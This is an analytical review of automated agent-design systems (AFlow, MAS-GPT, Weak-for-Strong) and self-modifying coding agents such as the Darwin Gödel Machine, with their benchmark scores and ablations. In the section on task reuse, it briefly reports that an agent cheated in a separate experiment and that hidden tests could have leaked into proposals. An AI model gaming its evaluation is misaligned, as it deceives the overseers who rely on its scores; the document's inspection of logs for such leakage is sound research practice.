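The MATH search reached its best validation score in round 5. Round 2 added the Python operator and raised the score from 48.7% to 52.4%. Round 3 added a choice among several answers, which raised it to 52.8%, and round 5 included a more detailed written solution among the answers being compared, which raised it to 55.1%.

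The log also shows that Claude proposed the same change to the round 2 workflow three times, in almost the same words, with results of 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. The score apparently depended heavily on how Claude implemented the idea. If the stored experience labels an idea a failure after one bad implementation, it could steer the search away from something useful, although in this case it did not prevent the repeats.

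### What AFlow gained, and at what cost

The workflows, run with GPT-4o mini, averaged 80.3% over six test sets in question answering, programming and mathematics. Self-consistency, the best hand-designed method, averaged 76.0%, and a single plain call to the model averaged 72.8%. The 5.7% improvement over hand-designed methods in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute difference is 4.3 percentage points. The algorithm chooses the best workflow using separate validation questions, so this selection should not inflate the test scores.

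The largest gain over the best hand-designed method was 9.8 points, on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The winning workflow on MBPP writes three solutions, picks one, tests it and tries to repair it if it fails. MBPP has no public tests, so Zhang, Xiang and colleagues gave the testing operator the first test case of each problem. Self-consistency and the other hand-designed methods in the comparison had no testing step. A programmer could have written this loop in a few hours, and the researchers note that it resembles earlier hand-made workflows.

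The claimed 19.5% advantage over Meta Agent Search is less reliable. In the AFlow experiments, Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2%, worse than a single plain call. Nie and colleagues later ran both methods with GPT-4o as designer and the same executor. On the four test sets that the two papers share, AFlow's average went from 78.7% to 78.8% and Meta Agent Search's from 62.0% to 74.6%, which reduced the gap from about 17 points to 4. This isn't an exact replication because the papers used different designers, but most of the original gap seems to come from an unusually poor run of Meta Agent Search.

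AFlow is cheap to run. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, Nie and colleagues spent $1.30 and 61 minutes on an AFlow search, compared with $20.90 and 131 minutes on Meta Agent Search. The costs include testing, but the times do not. The AFlow search cost so little partly because the validation set had only 33 problems.

The finished workflow was also cheap to run. With GPT-4o mini, it solved 94.7% of the HumanEval test problems for 5 cents, while self-consistency solved 91.6% for 18 cents. A single call to the larger GPT-4o solved 93.9% for 64 cents. The test set has 131 problems, so the workflow beat GPT-4o by one problem and self-consistency by four. These margins are small, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. The savings show that a designed workflow can be less wasteful than those El and colleagues measured.

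AFlow's operators include some human design. When Zhang, Xiang and colleagues removed the operators, AFlow still reached 93.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 93.5% for the full system, and built a workflow that compares several solutions. The designer model's prompt already recommends generating several answers and voting on them, although the researchers describe the workflow as a surprising, independent development. *A²Flow* (2025) has a model generate the operators from examples, and reports gains of 2.4% and 19.3% over leading alternatives on general and embodied tasks, with 37% less resource use.

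### MAS-GPT: one call, one program

AFlow finds one workflow for a whole class of queries. Ye and colleagues wanted a separate program for each query without having to search when the query arrives, so they did the search earlier, while preparing the training data.

Ye and colleagues began with more than 40 agent system designs, some from the literature and some their own. They took queries with checkable answers from the training portions of five datasets in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and used Llama-3-70B to run every design on every query. Many designs could solve the same query, which would give a model trained on them contradictory examples, so the researchers grouped similar queries and assigned each group the design that solved the most queries in it. A more advanced model then adapted the design to each query and wrote a rationale for it. They kept the adapted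 version only if it scored at least as well as the original.

This produced 11,442 pairs of queries and programs, with 7,580 distinct programs. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter designer on these pairs. When they skipped the grouping and paired each query with a random design that had solved it, the score on MATH fell from 68.7% to 60.3%.

One of the paper's examples is a physics question. An electric dipole has charges of 1.50 nanocoulombs separated by 6.20 micrometres, in a field of 1,100 newtons per coulomb. What is its dipole moment? The trained designer first writes a rationale and then a program, which reduces to this:

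```
def forward(task):
    candidates = []
    for i in range(2):
        draft, result = write_python_and_run(task)
        candidates.append(write_up(task, draft, result))
    for i in range(2):
        candidates.append(executor(task))
    return final_judgement(task, candidates)
```

When the workflow runs, the executor twice writes a Python program for the question, has the computer execute it, and turns the result into an answer. The executor then answers the question directly, also twice. A last call reads all four answers and gives the final one, bringing the total to at least seven executor calls. The correct answer needs one multiplication, 1.50 × 10⁻⁹ × 6.20 × 10⁻⁶ = 9.30 × 10⁻¹⁵ coulomb-metres, and the field strength is irrelevant.

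The designer's rationale already contains the formula, charge times separation, but the program includes neither the formula nor any mention of dipoles, and would run unchanged on a question about compound interest. The executor has to supply the physics, leave out the field strength and write correct Python. The designer contributes a sensible but quite generic decision to try two methods twice and compare the results.

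### How much of the result belongs to the executor

With Llama-3-70B as executor, MAS-GPT averaged 65.5% over eight benchmarks. Self-consistency, the best of ten alternatives, averaged 61.6%, and a single call averaged 59.8%. About half of the lead over self-consistency comes from one benchmark, GSM-Hard, where MAS-GPT scored 62.4% and self-consistency scored 47.2%. GSM-Hard takes school mathematics problems and replaces their numbers with much larger ones. A program that does the arithmetic in Python has an obvious advantage there over self-consistency, which makes five attempts at it in prose.

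On five of the benchmarks, the lead shrinks to 1.2 points with GPT-4o mini as the executor and 0.1 with Qwen2.5-72B. Llama-3-70B had also run the designs when Ye and colleagues built the training data, so the designer may have learned which programs suit Llama. Alternatively, Qwen may have needed less help because it is much better at mathematics.

On those five benchmarks, a single call to Llama-3-70B averages 57.2%. Using Llama-3-70B in MAS-GPT's programs raises the average by 8.0 points, while making the single call to Qwen2.5-72B instead raises it by 15.4 points, about twice as much.

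The gap between designer and executor was widest when Ye and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, to run MAS-GPT's programs on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The programs raised o1-preview's score by 13.3 percentage points over a single call, or four more of the competition's 30 problems. The sample is small, but the result is an example of a modest model specifying, in one call, a system far better at mathematics than itself, although nearly all of that ability was already in o1-preview.

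Ye and colleagues also report that the designer was useless before training. It wrote Python, but not programs that worked as effective agent systems.

### Weak-for-Strong: a small designer with feedback

An untrained model a quarter of that size does surprisingly well if it is given feedback on its earlier attempts. Nie and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model in a loop of ten rounds. In each round, the model analyses the earlier results and writes a workflow as a Python function. If the code crashes on a sample question, the model has up to three chances to fix it. It then receives the workflow's accuracy on a private validation set and examples of mistakes from a separate public set, so it never sees the questions used for scoring.

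To collect training data, they had it write five candidates per round and continued from the best. The reward for a candidate was

- 1 if it beat every earlier workflow in the sequence,
- 0.5 if it beat only the previous one,
- 0 otherwise.

Training then raised the probability of each candidate in proportion to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ = 0.4. Compared with a workflow that brought no improvement, a record-setting workflow counts about 12 times as much, and one with reward 0.5 counts 3.5 times as much. (The paper prints the formula with a plus sign where this weighting needs a multiplication, and as printed, the reward would have no effect on training.) The training set had only 212 sequences of one or two rounds each, and training took one GPU-hour.

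The sequences are short because the designer's memory is reset every two rounds and holds only the starting example and at most two recent workflows. The designer works even with this little history, which is consistent with El and colleagues' finding that a full archive did not help.

The next table gives test scores with GPT-4o mini as the executor. AFlow used GPT-4o as the designer. Training did not use the last two tests.

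| Test | Self-consistency | AFlow | 7B designer, untrained | 7B designer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 84.2 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| Multi-task (MMLU Pro) | 58.0 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 74.2 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 45.0 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH | 58.1 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 39.4 | 42.0 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 90.3 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 95.4 |
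| Average | 64.2 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 74.3 |

Even the untrained 7B model beat AFlow on six of the seven tests, though it was a much weaker designer than AFlow's and used half as many rounds. This suggests that a good loop with freedom to write any code helped more than a stronger designer. Training added another 5 points. When the model was trained to imitate the same data without the reward weighting, it averaged 67.7%, slightly worse than with no training, so the information about which attempts had succeeded was useful.

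This table gives weaker evidence of transfer. On the two unseen tests, the trained designer beat AFlow by about five science questions and four programming problems. A second experiment, which trained the designer on two sets of mathematics problems with GPT-3.5 Turbo as executor, is more convincing. The designer scored 86.5% on GSM8K and 61.8% on GSM-Hard, both unseen in training, against 76.8% and 40.6% for AFlow. But the training and test problems are all school mathematics, where the same method of writing Python and voting on the results applies.

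The programs are fairly simple. The one for MATH draws five answers at a moderate temperature, extracts the final result from each and returns the most common. This is self-consistency with the same number of answers as the baseline. If this program produced the 63.0% in the table, two versions of self-consistency differ by 4.9 points, presumably because of the prompt, the temperature or the way the code extracts answers. The reading program also returns the most common of five answers, with added instructions such as writing "3" instead of "three", which the scoring rule for reading rewards. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues likewise found that AFlow's workflows learned from the error logs to put answers in the expected format.

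Part of the measured improvement came from getting the executor to write answers it already had in a form the grader accepts. This is useful engineering, and people often get it wrong by hand, but we learn little from it about how to design agents. Other gains came from extra computation. The workflow for MMLU Pro collects up to 15 answers and then has the executor revise each one, while self-consistency collects five.

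It is also uncertain how much weaker the designer was. It has 7 billion parameters and surely has less general knowledge than GPT-4o mini, but it is specialised for coding, so it may not be much worse at its job of writing 30 lines of Python.

Two related systems fall between these approaches. *AutoFlow* (2024) had already used reinforcement learning to fine-tune an open model that writes workflows. According to Nie and colleagues, ScoreFlow trains its designer on preferences derived from evaluation scores, but the designer does not react to results in a loop.

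### Generated workflows against a single agent

All these comparisons leave open whether one well-prompted agent could do as well as a generated workflow, and several papers from 2026 address this. Some of the evidence goes against the workflows. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that self-consistency beat Meta Agent Search with GPT-5. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* found that one model playing all the roles in a single conversation can match a workflow at lower cost. The workflows it tested included some that AFlow had found, with Claude Sonnet 4 as designer and GPT-4o mini as executor.

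That second result shows that the roles don't need separate conversations, but it doesn't show that designing the workflow was unnecessary. The "single agent" still follows the generated workflow, because the code inserts each role's prompt into one conversation in the order the workflow prescribes. This saves money because the model doesn't have to process the shared text again.

The paper also proves that the two ways of running a workflow give the same distribution of transcripts, assuming that every role sees the whole conversation so far. The proof doesn't cover a vote among independent answers, because each of those is written without seeing the others, whereas in a single conversation the second answer can copy the first. For those workflows, the evidence is the measured scores.

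*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) reviews the broader evidence and accepts most of the criticism. It reports that on short questions, automatically designed systems improve on a single agent with self-consistency by at most a few points, and that majority voting accounts for most of the gains researchers had credited to debate between agents. But it argues that these questions are the wrong test, because a problem that one agent can solve alone can't show whether coordination helps. This is a fair objection to the benchmarks, but it also means that the gains reported for AFlow, MAS-GPT and Weak-for-Strong aren't evidence for coordination, since they were measured on such questions.

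Workflows do well on puzzles that need many dependent steps, which are a better test. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) used AFlow to generate 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of puzzle. On some of these puzzles, workflows that called only the small models GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano far outperformed one call to the full GPT-5.4. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 89.1% on a navigation puzzle, from 3.3% to 35.9% on magic squares, and from 46.7% to 84.9% on a puzzle about reordering items with a stack.

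These gains are too large to come from luck or formatting. But the single agent had only one attempt, while the workflows could make many calls, and some cost over $3 for a batch of 20 puzzles. A magic square is also easy to check, so an agent that retried until its answer passed might close much of the gap. Giving GPT-5.4 the same budget, a way to check its work and a simple loop would show how much of the gain comes from the workflows' design.

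## The Darwin Gödel Machine and earlier agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents, unlike the designers in Meta Agent Search and AFlow, edit their own scaffolds, and the edited version makes the next edit. This is usually called self-modification. It is appealing because improvements might compound.

### Three earlier systems

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried this with a program they call an improver. It takes a piece of code s that attempts some task, a function u that scores such code, and a language model L, and returns a better piece of code, I(u, s, L). The improver they started from asks the model for several improved versions and returns the one with the highest score. But an improver is code too, so it can also work on itself. All it needs is a score for improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues used the average score of the code that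 an improver produces on a set D of ordinary tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

In round t, the current improver rewrites itself to raise this score, so that I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

With GPT-4, one to three rounds of self-improvement produced improvers that did better on new instances of a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy data. GPT-4's rewrites introduced search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, self-improvement made the scores worse. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better GPT-4 improvers after four rounds and ran it on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all five, by widely varying amounts. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a logic problem with many conditions to satisfy at once, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about where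 to place facilities.

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that rewrites its own code while running. The agent can read its code from the computer's memory, test its current way of answering questions, replace any part of the code, or call itself again to continue. It replaces code by monkey patching, which means assigning a new function to an existing name in a running Python program. Because the main routine is a function that calls itself, a new version of it takes effect at the next call. The agent can therefore change both how it answers questions and how it decides on changes.

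Yin and colleagues used the same four question sets as Hu and colleagues, and restricted the agent to GPT-3.5 for a fair comparison. The agent scored 64.2% in mathematics, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, but led by only 0.3 to 1.5 points on the other three sets. Even the lead in mathematics may have little to do with self-modification, because Meta Agent Search reached 67.5% on that test when it started from an empty archive.

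Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) moved to software engineering in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which describes an agent that solves programming problems and also edits its own source files. Zhang and colleagues, who were developing the Darwin Gödel Machine at about the same time, describe this approach as hill climbing, because it always builds on the best version so far. When they used that rule in their own system, an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 39.7%. With their own rule, which also builds on weaker versions, the score reached 50.0%.

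### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single agent in its archive. This agent runs Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a loop, much like the one that repaired the date parser, with a command shell and a file editor as its tools. The editor can only display or overwrite whole files. The search has 80 iterations, and each produces one new agent. An outer loop selects parents, runs the tests and maintains the archive.

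To pick a parent, the outer loop draws at random from the agents that score below 100%. The probability of agent i is

p_i = w_i / Σ_j w_j, with w_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

where α_i is the agent's score as a fraction, and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. The exponential term favours high scores: between 20% and 50%, each additional ten points roughly doubles the weight. Dividing by 1 + n_i spreads the search around. An agent that scores 50% starts with about ten times the weight of one that scores 20%, but after it has had nine working children, it has about the same weight as a childless agent at 20%. No eligible agent's probability ever falls to zero.

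OpenAI's reasoning model o1 then receives the parent's source code and the record of one task the parent failed, including the log of the attempt, the submitted fix, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results. It proposes one general improvement to the parent and writes it up as a software issue, like those in SWE-bench. Its prompt contains a fair amount of human advice, such as to keep tools general enough for any repository and to avoid endless loops.

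The main text of the paper describes the parent agent as analysing its own logs, and only the appendix makes clear that o1 analyses them. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself. In these experiments, though, a model outside the agent chose what to change, using a prompt that no agent could edit.

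Next, the parent receives the issue and a copy of its own code. It resolves the issue as it would any other, and the modified copy becomes the child.

The child first attempts 10 SWE-bench tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, agents that solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks go on to a set of 50. Stopping weak agents early saves a lot of money, because testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350.

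The outer loop adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children met these conditions.

An agent can change its own prompts, tools and control flow, but not Claude's weights, o1's role, the rule for selecting parents, the archive or the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues kept the search process fixed because of their limited computing budget, and note that a coding agent could in principle edit the code for that process too. With a fixed benchmark, the search doesn't need a person to assess every version. By contrast, Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, depended on its user to judge the results and discard the bad ones.

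### Two attempts at a better editor

To correct one line of a 1,000-line file with the starting editor, the model has to write out all 1,000 lines again and could introduce a mistake in any of them. At least two agents in the SWE-bench run received improvements meant to solve this problem, with very different results.

Agent 24 has no overwrite command. It has one called `str_replace` instead, for which the model supplies the exact text to find and the text to put in its place. Slightly abridged, the core of the new code is:

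```
content = read_file(path)
occurrences = content.count(old_str)
if occurrences == 0:
    return "Error: Could not find the exact text"
elif occurrences > 1:
    return "Error: Found multiple occurrences"
else:
    write_file(path, content.replace(old_str, new_str))
```

If the line `if day > 28:` appears twice in the date parser, the command returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. The model can then try again with a longer passage that appears only once.

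Agent 6 kept the overwrite command and gained options for editing by line number or by matching a piece of text. The model has to describe each edit as a list of structured actions. Text replacement changes every match in the file, even when only one needs to change. A safety check cancels the edit if the first or last three lines of the file change too much, which could block a legitimate change to the import statements at the top.

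Agent 6 scored 23.3% (14 of 60 tasks) and agent 24 scored 40.5% (81 of 200). Zhang and colleagues present the pair as an example of how much the implementation of an idea can matter. The comparison is imperfect because the agents were scored on different numbers of tasks and agent 24 built on an editor that could already display a selected range of lines. But agent 24 must have solved at least 25 of the first 60 tasks to qualify for the longer test, so it was clearly the better agent.

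Much of the credit for agent 24 belongs to o1. Its proposal already named the command and both parameters, and required that the text occur exactly once. The parent agent only had to implement this specification. For agent 6, o1 had asked more vaguely for line-based or token-based editing with safeguards, and the result was a more complicated tool. (The appendix prints the two proposals under each other's headings, but the code shows which is which.)

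### What the final agents contain

Six edits separate the best SWE-bench agent from the starting agent:

- After each attempt, it checks that the fix changes at least one file other than a test. If not, it tries again, with a limit of three attempts.
- The editor can display a selected range of lines.
- The editor replaces exact text instead of overwriting the file.
- When the conversation becomes too long for the model, it summarises the older messages and continues.
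- It produces up to three candidate fixes, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model compare them.
- Each new attempt includes the earlier fixes and their test results in its prompt, and the model compares candidates only if they tie for the best test score.

These are sensible changes that an experienced engineer might make, though some are rather crude. For example, the check for test files looks only at how a file's path begins and whether it ends in `_test.py`, so it would treat `parser/tests/test_dates.py` as ordinary source code.

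The edits also show that, besides its two tools, the starting agent already had functions for running a project's existing tests, scoring the results and breaking ties between candidate fixes. The edit that introduced several candidates connected these functions to the main routine.

The best Polyglot agent changed in similar ways. It makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each one, and includes an analysis of the results in the next prompt. Its editor gained commands to replace text, insert text and undo a change.

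Both final agents can therefore use several times as much computation per task as the starting agent, which makes one attempt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, although they found some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They report no test in which the starting agent gets three attempts and the same functions for choosing among them. Extra attempts can't explain all of the improvement, though, since agent 24 had doubled the starting score before the search introduced multiple attempts.

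### What the comparisons show about self-modification

After 80 iterations, the best agent scored 50.0% on the SWE-bench subset. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three variants, each with one part changed:

| Version | Which agent makes the edit | How the parent is chosen | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
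| Starting agent | none | none | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | the parent | weighted draw from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | always the starting agent | weighted draw from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | the parent | always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | the parent | always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed-editor variant involves no self-improvement, because the starting agent makes every edit. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. On SWE-bench, a starting agent that solved only a fifth of the tasks produced one that solved almost twice as many with the same base model. The starting agent did not need to be strong to do this, though it relied on o1 to propose the changes and on the outer loop to select the results.

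Self-modification could account for the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The evidence is moderately good. On 200 tasks, a gap of 11 points is a little over two standard errors, though the standard error covers only the sampling of tasks and not variation between searches. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the fixed-editor variant is about as stable, its 28.0% is too low to be an unlucky run.

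A plausible explanation for the gap is that a fixed editor has to keep overwriting whole files, while later agents in the full system can make small, precise changes to themselves. Over 80 iterations, the fixed-editor variant produced 26 children that could still edit code (32.5%), compared with 41 (51.3%) in the full system.

The larger number of working agents also makes the comparison less equal than it looks. Each working agent takes the 60-task test, and strong ones go on to 200 tasks, so the full system spent about $22,000 while the fixed-editor variant spent about $10,000. With the same budget, the variant could have run much longer. Zhang and colleagues reply that its gains had already tapered off, and that they prefer a method that keeps improving, even at a higher cost. This is reasonable if the variant had reached its limit, but a longer run would have been a better test.

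The variant without an archive is a weaker test of the archive's value than the greedy variant. It replaces the current agent with its child whenever the child works, even if the child scores much lower. Because it doesn't select for performance, it isn't surprising that it made little progress. The greedy variant does select for performance but ignores weaker agents. It scored 10.3 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot, which supports the argument that weaker agents can be useful stepping stones. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent also include two that scored lower than their parents.

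The greedy variant modifies itself, but it scored only 0.7 points higher than the fixed-editor variant on SWE-bench. So in these runs, neither self-modification alone nor a varied choice of parents alone raised the score much above 40%.

None of these comparisons shows acceleration, which would mean that improvements come faster as the agent gets better. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post about the joint project, Sakana AI writes that the ability to self-modify "speeds up its own learning" and cites the fixed-editor comparison as evidence. That comparison supports the claim that a search goes further when the editing agent can improve, but a difference in final scores can't establish acceleration.

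The SWE-bench run looks more like a slowdown. If the agents are numbered in the order they were created, the first 24 children raised the score by 20.5 points, and the next 56 raised it by another 9.5. The agents' ability to modify agents could still have been improving at an accelerating rate, since a search is likely to find the easy improvements early, and the tasks still unsolved are harder. To find out, researchers would have to measure that ability directly in each agent.

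### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

Improvements can compound only if Zhang and colleagues' assumption about coding and self-modification is true. They contrast their system with other self-improving systems, whose tasks may require different skills from self-improvement. For example, an agent selected for its skill at school mathematics won't necessarily get better at editing Python files.

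A direct test would give the starting agent and the final agent the same set of proposals to implement in the same parent, and score the children. Zhang and colleagues report no such test. Their best evidence is that the full system produces a higher share of working children, which suggests that the improved agents damage their own code less often.

The assumption is easier to accept because self-modification in this system requires little of the agent. o1 decides what to change and writes the specification, and the agent implements it. SWE-bench measures almost exactly this ability to implement a written issue in a Python repository. The scores therefore provide no evidence that the agents get better at deciding what to change, which a system would also need to do to improve without limit.

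Zelikman and colleagues warned about their own system that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks isn't necessarily better at optimising itself. The Polyglot run of the Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of the two abilities diverging. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the benchmark tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the self-modifications. The final scaffold raised o3-mini's score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%, but Claude's only from 32.0% to 33.3%.

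So the model and scaffold that modified the agent's code had together hardly improved at coding, as measured by Polyglot. Yet this run beat its fixed-editor variant by 10 points. Perhaps the better editing tools helped Claude more with the agent's own codebase, which has many files, than with Polyglot's exercises, which mostly involve one. If so, the agent did get better at modifying itself, but its Polyglot score was a poor measure of that improvement.

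### How far the improvements transfer

Zhang and colleagues tested each final agent with other models and on the benchmark not used to develop it. The next table gives the starting and final agents' scores under the same conditions.

| Agent developed on | Tested on | Base model | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
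| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent transferred well to another benchmark and a newer model. Although its search had used no Polyglot tasks, it doubled the starting score on Polyglot and did nearly as well as the agent developed on that benchmark. The largest gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search. With the starting scaffold, this model did no better than its predecessor, so the scaffold was evidently limiting its performance.

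The Polyglot agent transferred poorly. Its 4.5-point advantage on SWE-bench is nine tasks out of 200, well within the range of chance, and its gains with the two Claude models are about three exercises out of 225. Zhang and colleagues still take the Claude results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. It seems more likely that the search compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude doesn't share. Switching the starting agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would alone have raised the score to 32.0%, slightly more than the search achieved.

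Zhang and colleagues also ran a search using only the Python exercises in Polyglot. The resulting agent did somewhat worse in the other five languages than an agent developed on all six, but still far better than the starting agent. The researchers consider some adaptation to particular tasks desirable, because different kinds of work need different tools. They suggest running the search on a wide range of tasks to develop a more general agent.

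### The low starting point

The starting agent was far below the standard of its time. OpenHands, a human-built agent that used the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 51.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks and was then the best open-source system whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain therefore took it from well behind agents built by human engineers to about level with them. The search did not have to discover anything those engineers didn't already know, and Claude and o1 may have seen similar designs in their training data.

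Zhang and colleagues say they kept the starting agent simple on purpose, so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. This is a fair way to show that the loop works, but it makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. The starting agent's editor could only overwrite whole files, and removing this obvious handicap was part of how agent 24 got from 20.0% to 40.5%. If the starting agent had come with a normal editor, the search would have had less to gain. They didn't start a search from an agent as good as OpenHands, so it's unclear whether the method can improve on a scaffold that people have already refined.

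The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves open whether a longer run would catch up with the best closed-source agents, which were still ahead. It accepts that simpler scaffolds may be enough for current coding benchmarks as base models improve, but predicts that harder real-world work will still require components whose role a model can't take over, such as external memory, parallel workflows and advanced tools. It also points out that companies employ teams of expert engineers to build competing agents, so $22,000 for an automated search may be cheap by comparison.

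### The reuse of tasks

The same SWE-bench tasks were used to diagnose failures, select parents and measure the final result, so the 50.0% score is probably somewhat too high. The best agent's score on the 50 Polyglot tasks was also somewhat too high. o1 could see the hidden tests as well, so it might have passed answers to the agents through its proposals. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no solutions written into the code, and the six edits to the final agent are general. The inspection was worthwhile because an agent did cheat in a separate experiment with a different goal.

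The 200 tasks were also less varied than SWE-bench Verified as a whole. They come from three projects, compared with 12 in the full benchmark, and 153 of them are from Django, a framework for building websites. They don't seem to have been unusually easy, since OpenHands solved 51.0% of them and 53.0% of the full benchmark. But a scaffold could still adapt to how these three projects organise their code and tests.

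*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) objects more broadly that the gains of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of Robeyns and colleagues' agent do not by themselves establish improvement outside the tasks measured. The strongest answer, which Zhang and colleagues also give, is the SWE-bench agent's result on Polyglot, a benchmark it had no opportunity to adapt to. That result is good evidence that at least the SWE-bench search found something generally useful to coding agents.

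It is weaker evidence about the size of the improvement on SWE-bench itself. The obvious check would be to run the starting and final agents on the 300 tasks that the search never used, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. At $350 for 60 tasks, it would have cost about $1,750 per agent, or somewhat more for an agent that makes up to three attempts.

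## The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high benchmark scores because Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that code better also produce better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues dispute this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). A mediocre agent's descendants can outscore a high-scoring agent whose own descendants never improve. The group therefore built a search that judges an agent by how its descendants score. One member, Schmidhuber, proposed the original Gödel machine.

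### How well a score predicts descendants' success

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues examined the trees of agents from three searches. For every agent, they compared the highest score among its descendants with the signal that the search uses to choose parents. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and Robeyns and colleagues' agent, they took this signal to be the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the signal is the pooled success rate of the agent and its descendants. To make the test fair, they calculated this rate without the agent's own results or the whole branch containing its best descendant.

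The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no linear relation. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more test results.

| Search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
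| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicted how well its descendants did. Wang and colleagues conclude that coding skill does not reliably indicate the capacity for self-improvement, but noise in the scores could explain part of the weak correlation. A score near 50% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the agents' true abilities have a standard deviation of about the same size, half the variance in the scores is noise, and no correlation with the scores can exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. The pooled signal is less noisy because it draws on more tests.

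Using two different models also weakens the link. In the SWE-bench runs, GPT-5 made the self-modifications, while the weaker GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. The score therefore measures how well a scaffold works with GPT-5 mini, but the quality of its descendants depends on how well it works with GPT-5.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's higher correlations also rely on hindsight, because they measure how well some branches of a family predict another branch's performance. This is useful only once the family exists, since the only signal for an agent without children is its own score. The three sets of correlations come from different searches, so they don't compare the three predictors on the same agents, and they have no margins of error.

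### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, a notion that Wang and colleagues take from Julian Huxley. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity as

CMP_π(T, a) = E[ U( argmax Score_π(a′) ) ], with a′ ranging over C(T_B, a)

Here T is the current tree of agents, a is the agent the search might develop, and π is the search method. T_B is the tree when the budget runs out, and C(T_B, a) is the part of that tree made up of a and its descendants. Score_π is the rule for choosing a final agent, and U is an agent's true success rate.

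Suppose the search modifies agent a now, continues as usual until its budget runs out, and then chooses an agent from a's clade. The clade metaproductivity of a is the chosen agent's true success rate, averaged over all the ways the search could go. It depends on the search as well as on a, so it may be higher with 200 edits left than with two.

Nobody can calculate this average, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by dividing the tests that the clade has passed so far by the tests it has taken. Suppose two agents have two children each, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks:

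| Parent | Its own result | Its children's results | Clade total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20, 7 of 20 | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20, 15 of 20 | 36 of 60 | 60% |

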